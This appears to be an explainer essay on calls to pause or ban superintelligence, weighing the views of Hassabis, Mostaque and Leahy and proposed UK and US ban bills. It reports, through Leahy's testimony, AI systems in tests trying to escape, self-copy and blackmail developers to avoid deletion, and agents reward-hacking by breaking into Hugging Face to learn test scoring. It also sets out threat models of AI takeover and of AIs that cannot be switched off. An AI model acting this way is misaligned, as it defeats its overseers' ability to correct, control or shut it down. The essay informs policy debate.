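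Google DeepMind is one of those leading companies. If Turner is even roughly right, each new Gemini model brings the danger closer, and Hassabis's speeches don't make up for that. Turner's departure also bears on whether Google deserves trust. He wrote that he left because Google had signed a Pentagon deal without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hassabis left the chief executive's job in August, but not in protest. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti (2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*) that nobody had pushed him out and that he found science more satisfying than being a technology executive.

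Hassabis argues that stopping alone would achieve nothing. In January he thought Chinese companies were perhaps only six months behind the frontier, so others would soon take Google's place if it stopped. Running a lab also helps him get a hearing. Before he published the July plan, he briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival labs, and few of them would have given as much time to someone who had closed his lab. He also argues that the market rewards caution, because business customers want guarantees and will drop a supplier whose model goes badly wrong.

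The market argument covers only failures that customers notice and care about, so it gives a company little reason to prevent harm to outsiders or an accident with a model it hasn't sold yet. The competition argument is better, but every leading developer can use it, and when they all act on it they produce what Hassabis has called a "race to the bottom", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He also helped create the competition he now describes as a constraint. In the interview with Fortune, he discussed how DeepMind's sale to Google inspired Elon Musk and Sam Altman to join forces, and in 2015 they and others founded OpenAI.

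Labs also have options between racing and stopping. Hassabis said in January that Chinese companies had yet to show they could innovate beyond the frontier. If they mostly follow, slower progress at the frontier would slow them too, at least for a while, and the leading Western labs could gain some time without a global agreement. That reasoning fails if Delangue is right that Chinese developers may soon lead. Hassabis's July essay includes no test result or level of risk at which Google DeepMind would, on its own, hold back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra that September.

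## Who has called for a pause or a ban, and on what grounds?

Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Mostaque was then running a company that gave its models away. Leahy now campaigns for governments to ban superintelligence.

### Mostaque's worst case

In May 2023 the BBC asked Mostaque what the worst outcome might be. He answered that AI "proliferates and basically it controls humanity", and imagined a million copies replicating themselves (Mollman, 2023, *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario*). He expected a milder outcome, like the one in the film *Her*, where AI companions outgrow people and leave. "Humans are a bit boring," he said, though he added that he could be wrong and that the public should discuss it.

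Mostaque could sign the pause letter without changing his business, because it didn't apply to image generators like Stable Diffusion. In the week of the BBC interview, Stability released a text-to-animation tool and was looking for investors at a $4 billion valuation, four times that of the previous October. He also saw openness as a safeguard. He said developers of open models don't have to ask for trust, because outsiders can see what they do and criticise it.

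But his worst case starts with AI proliferating, and a company that releases open weights spreads its model on purpose. That matters little for an image generator but would matter a lot for the uncontrollable agents he described to the BBC. He therefore needed to name a level of ability above which a developer should stop publishing weights, but he didn't do so in his remarks to the BBC, as Mollman reported them.

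VentureBeat accused him in June 2023 of mixing doom with hype. Before the extinction statement came out, he had told VentureBeat's reporter over dinner that he was working on a new letter with even more prominent signatories. When the statement appeared, he tweeted that "we got (almost) the entire AI crew together", and soon afterwards told the AI researcher Andrew Ng that AI's net benefit would be "immense". *Forbes* had just reported that he exaggerated his credentials and misled investors, and he complained about the report. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, said that talk of existential risk was "sucking the air out of the room".

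Mostaque probably did enjoy the publicity, but he could consistently expect huge benefits from AI and also think it might kill everyone, and he kept warning after he left Stability. In December 2024, nine months after resigning, he posted on X that his p(doom), the probability of AI wiping out humanity, was 50%, with no time limit. His 2025 book, The Last Economy, is mainly about what happens to work and money once AI can think more cheaply than people.

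### Leahy's argument

As a teenager, Leahy wanted to build AGI to cure diseases. When GPT-2 came out in 2019, he rebuilt it, hoping to learn how to make such systems safer, and decided that understanding them would take decades. He told the German channel Everlast AI that he left open-source work because his collaborators weren't fundamentally interested in safety. He then founded Conjecture, but closed it because he couldn't find enough money for safety research. By then he was advising ControlAI, which Conjecture's co-founder Gabriel Alfour had helped set up.

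He has made his case to Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 1 December 2025 (*Evidence*, 2025) and to its Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications on 15 April 2026 (*Evidence*, 2026).

Leahy starts from the fact that developers don't understand the systems they train. Engineers feed data into a neural network, and training sets billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Leahy quoted Dario Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how the models work, and said he thought it was too high. He told the senators that a nuclear regulator licenses a reactor only after its designers have shown in detail why it is safe, and that nobody could do the same for superintelligence.

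Observing what an AI system does is less reassuring than observing what a drug does. Doctors gave anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see the effects. But Leahy told the MPs that developers often discover an AI system's abilities long after they have built it. Unlike an anaesthetic, an AI system can also behave differently because someone is testing it.

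He then argues that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them. He told the senators that in tests some systems had tried to escape, copy themselves to other servers or blackmail developers who threatened to delete them, though nobody had programmed them to do so. By August 2026 he could also cite the break-in at Hugging Face. Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, summarises his explanation that developers train agents by rewarding results, which produces systems that will lie, cheat and exploit any loophole to get the reward. In Ashby's summary, the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal test answers. METR's investigation found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, though they still broke into another company to do so.

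Leahy expects the gap to widen suddenly once AI can do AI research without human help, since each system could then build a better one. He told the MPs that when someone builds the first AI able to do this, "it might already be too late".

He expects millions or billions of AIs to compete with one another for resources, while humans take up land, food and energy and own nuclear weapons. He doesn't think the AIs would hate people, and compares the situation to people building a car park without sparing the ants. This is also a reply to Mostaque's hope, because an AI that finds people boring may still compete with them for electricity. He doesn't expect anyone to be able to switch the AI off either, because it would be earning its owners a fortune and running on many servers. He compares this to trying to switch off Google.

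This is the weakest step in Leahy's argument. He often says it is hard to imagine such a world going well, but that is little evidence that it would go badly. Some systems might care about people, or people might keep enough control over chips and power stations to bargain. But his argument doesn't require certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, gives around 10% as a common expert estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, and no government would license a power station with that level of risk.

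Leahy called the AI race "a pretty classic market failure", in which the most reckless companies move fastest and none provides enough safety for the public. He concludes that governments must forbid everyone from building superintelligence, and he thinks companies are hurrying to finish before the law catches up with them. Hassabis describes the competitive pressure in much the same way but concludes that he should keep building while he looks for an agreement.

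### How soon he expects it

Leahy's best-known forecast is "We still have 18 months!", which the headline of Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025) attributes to him. The transcript is dated 1 October 2025, but the conversation must be from around the middle of 2026, because he discusses the US government's withdrawal of Fable and says he has already shut his company.

His words were more careful than the headline. He said that if AI improves itself as fast as he expects, that is probably the point of no return, and he thought it "quite possible within the next 18 months", or by roughly the end of 2027. If self-improvement is slow, "then it's not over yet". By the point of no return he meant humanity losing control, which he thinks would happen well before everyone died, perhaps a year before or perhaps twenty.

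When the interviewer asked for his p(doom), he gave no number. He said that things look very bad if governments do nothing, but that they can still act. He had also been asked whether stopping that day would be enough. He first put the chance that it was already too late at 30–40%, then at 10–20%, and finally at "maybe 10%". These are plainly guesses, so the exact figures mean little.

His other forecasts are similar. In December 2025 he told the MPs that leading scientists thought superintelligence could arrive by 2030. In April he told the senators that experts widely expected it within two to five years and that few thought it was more than ten years away. According to Ashby, he estimated in August that the situation would become catastrophic in two to three years.

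The claim about experts goes too far. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Many of those researchers have probably moved their estimates earlier since then, but Leahy talks mostly to people in AI companies and the safety movement, who tend to expect it sooner.

### What he wants to forbid

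Leahy told the senators that "it should be illegal to attempt to build superintelligence." He compares this to the law on nuclear bombs, which makes it a crime to try to build one even if the attempt fails. He wants police and the military to enforce the ban domestically. He also wants countries to promise not to build superintelligence and to let others check, with the Americans and Chinese inspecting each other. Countries that break the rules would face sanctions. As a last resort, he would "reserve the right to self-defence", as against weapons of mass destruction.

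He also wants governments to regulate the precursors to superintelligence, above all AI that builds better AI. But he doesn't want to slow data centre construction in the West, because he thinks the companies would move to China or elsewhere.

On Modern CTO's podcast, Leahy said that ControlAI borrows its definition of superintelligence from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. He summarised the definition as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. When the host asked where the line lay between that and current models, Leahy said nobody knew. He compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in thick fog, and said the driver should stop or go very slowly.

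This goes much further than the six-month halt in the pause letter, which was meant to be voluntary at first. Leahy wants the ban enforced by criminal law from the start and lifted only when scientists know how to control superintelligence, which he thinks could take generations. But his ban is narrower in one respect, because he would let companies sell AI far stronger than GPT-4, while the letter's halt would have stopped the training of anything stronger than that model.

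A version of his plan reached the UK parliament in September 2026, when Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a bill. ControlAI says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban. The bill targets systems that can seriously damage national security by disabling or bypassing the human authorities responsible for it.

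In the United States, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, sets out prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

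Their definition is far wider than Leahy's. It includes any AI that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and it might already cover the best models on sale. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. By Leahy's reasoning that would be too late, because he thinks a finished superintelligence would be a file that nobody could ever be sure of deleting.

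### Would a ban work?

Leahy admits that AI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons. He told the MPs that uranium ore is bulky and centrifuge plants are visible from space (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Data centres are also hard to hide, but a finished model can spread anywhere, and its makers might not realise at first that it is superintelligent. He therefore wants inspectors to watch development. Under the 2025 treaty proposal, inspectors would track AI chips and limit the size of training runs, as part of a coalition led by the United States and China.

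Counting chips shows how much computing power a country has, but the ban depends on what its AI can do. If researchers find a way to get more ability from the same chips, a country could pass every inspection and still build the forbidden system. Alfour told the MPs that the precursors are "a moving target". Leahy mentioned an employee of a large technology company who said it couldn't shut down all its servers because nobody there knew where they all were. He told the story to support stop buttons in data centres, but it also suggests how much foreign inspectors might miss. Verification could probably delay superintelligence by years, but is much less likely to delay it for generations.

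The Conservative MP Michael Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. Alfour replied that a country that built superintelligence would lose control of it and suffer with everyone else. He conceded that countries gain a lot from stronger AI until it reaches superintelligence, so the race is real. Leahy also says "there is no winning", whoever builds superintelligence.

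If governments believed that, they would have a selfish reason to stop, even if they didn't like each other. But a government that thinks it can control superintelligence has good reason to continue, and so far most of the companies building advanced AI think they can manage it. Mensch has no plans to slow Mistral's work. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who testified beside Leahy in April, agreed that some uses of AI should be off limits, but said she didn't see everyone cooperating as needed.

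Leahy's favourite precedent is 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed both a nuclear arms treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The two treaties show that enemies can agree, but industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and the arms treaty left both sides with thousands of warheads and collapsed in 2019. Self-defence would be hardest to use against China, where it would matter most, because an attack on Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war.

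Leahy responds to the objection that a ban would deprive the world of new medicines by accusing companies of blurring the difference between kinds of AI. He says that someone who fears nuclear weapons isn't against electricity, and that AlphaFold is nowhere near superintelligence. He told the MPs that he wants to keep the benefits of current AI and "continue forward into more powerful applications".

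That works for AlphaFold but less well for the general AI scientist Hassabis hopes for. A system that could choose its own research questions in biology could probably do so in AI research too, and Leahy wants that ability restricted. A ban would therefore delay some cures, but the delay is worth it if superintelligence really carries a 10% risk of extinction.

Everlast AI's interviewer raised a worry close to Delangue's, that regulation would leave a few companies in control of AI. Leahy replied that the referee can't also be a player, and that elected governments should be in control. He added that giving every citizen an atomic bomb wouldn't make anyone safer. He has now almost reversed the position he started with at EleutherAI. He calls open release a Faustian pact because the public gets all of a model's dangers along with its benefits.

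The pause letter's results are a bad sign for other calls for a pause or ban. No leading laboratory stopped for six months, and no government imposed the moratorium. Elon Musk, its most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. The letter did help to make extinction a respectable subject, and that November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, which Leahy attended, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. ChatGPT had already alarmed many politicians, so it's hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. Its organisers were still asking for action in September 2026, when Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls by world leaders at the UN for pacing and coordination, but said that the urgency required "practical solutions".

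Leahy came closest to replying when a podcast host told him that nothing would change without a disaster on the scale of 9/11. He said there had been a warning shot every two months and nothing had happened. In his view, campaigners do 99% of the work before the decisive event, as the American civil rights movement did, so that bills and supporters are ready when it comes. He says that more than 90% of the people he meets in Congress had barely heard of superintelligence, and that over 80% leave a half-hour meeting worried. Those are his own estimates, and a worried member may still vote against his proposals. He also told the senators that more than 100 British MPs had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules.

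Out-Law noted that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely pass, and thought the American bill was unlikely to get far against a Republican majority and the Trump administration. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, but Trump can still veto any bill they pass.
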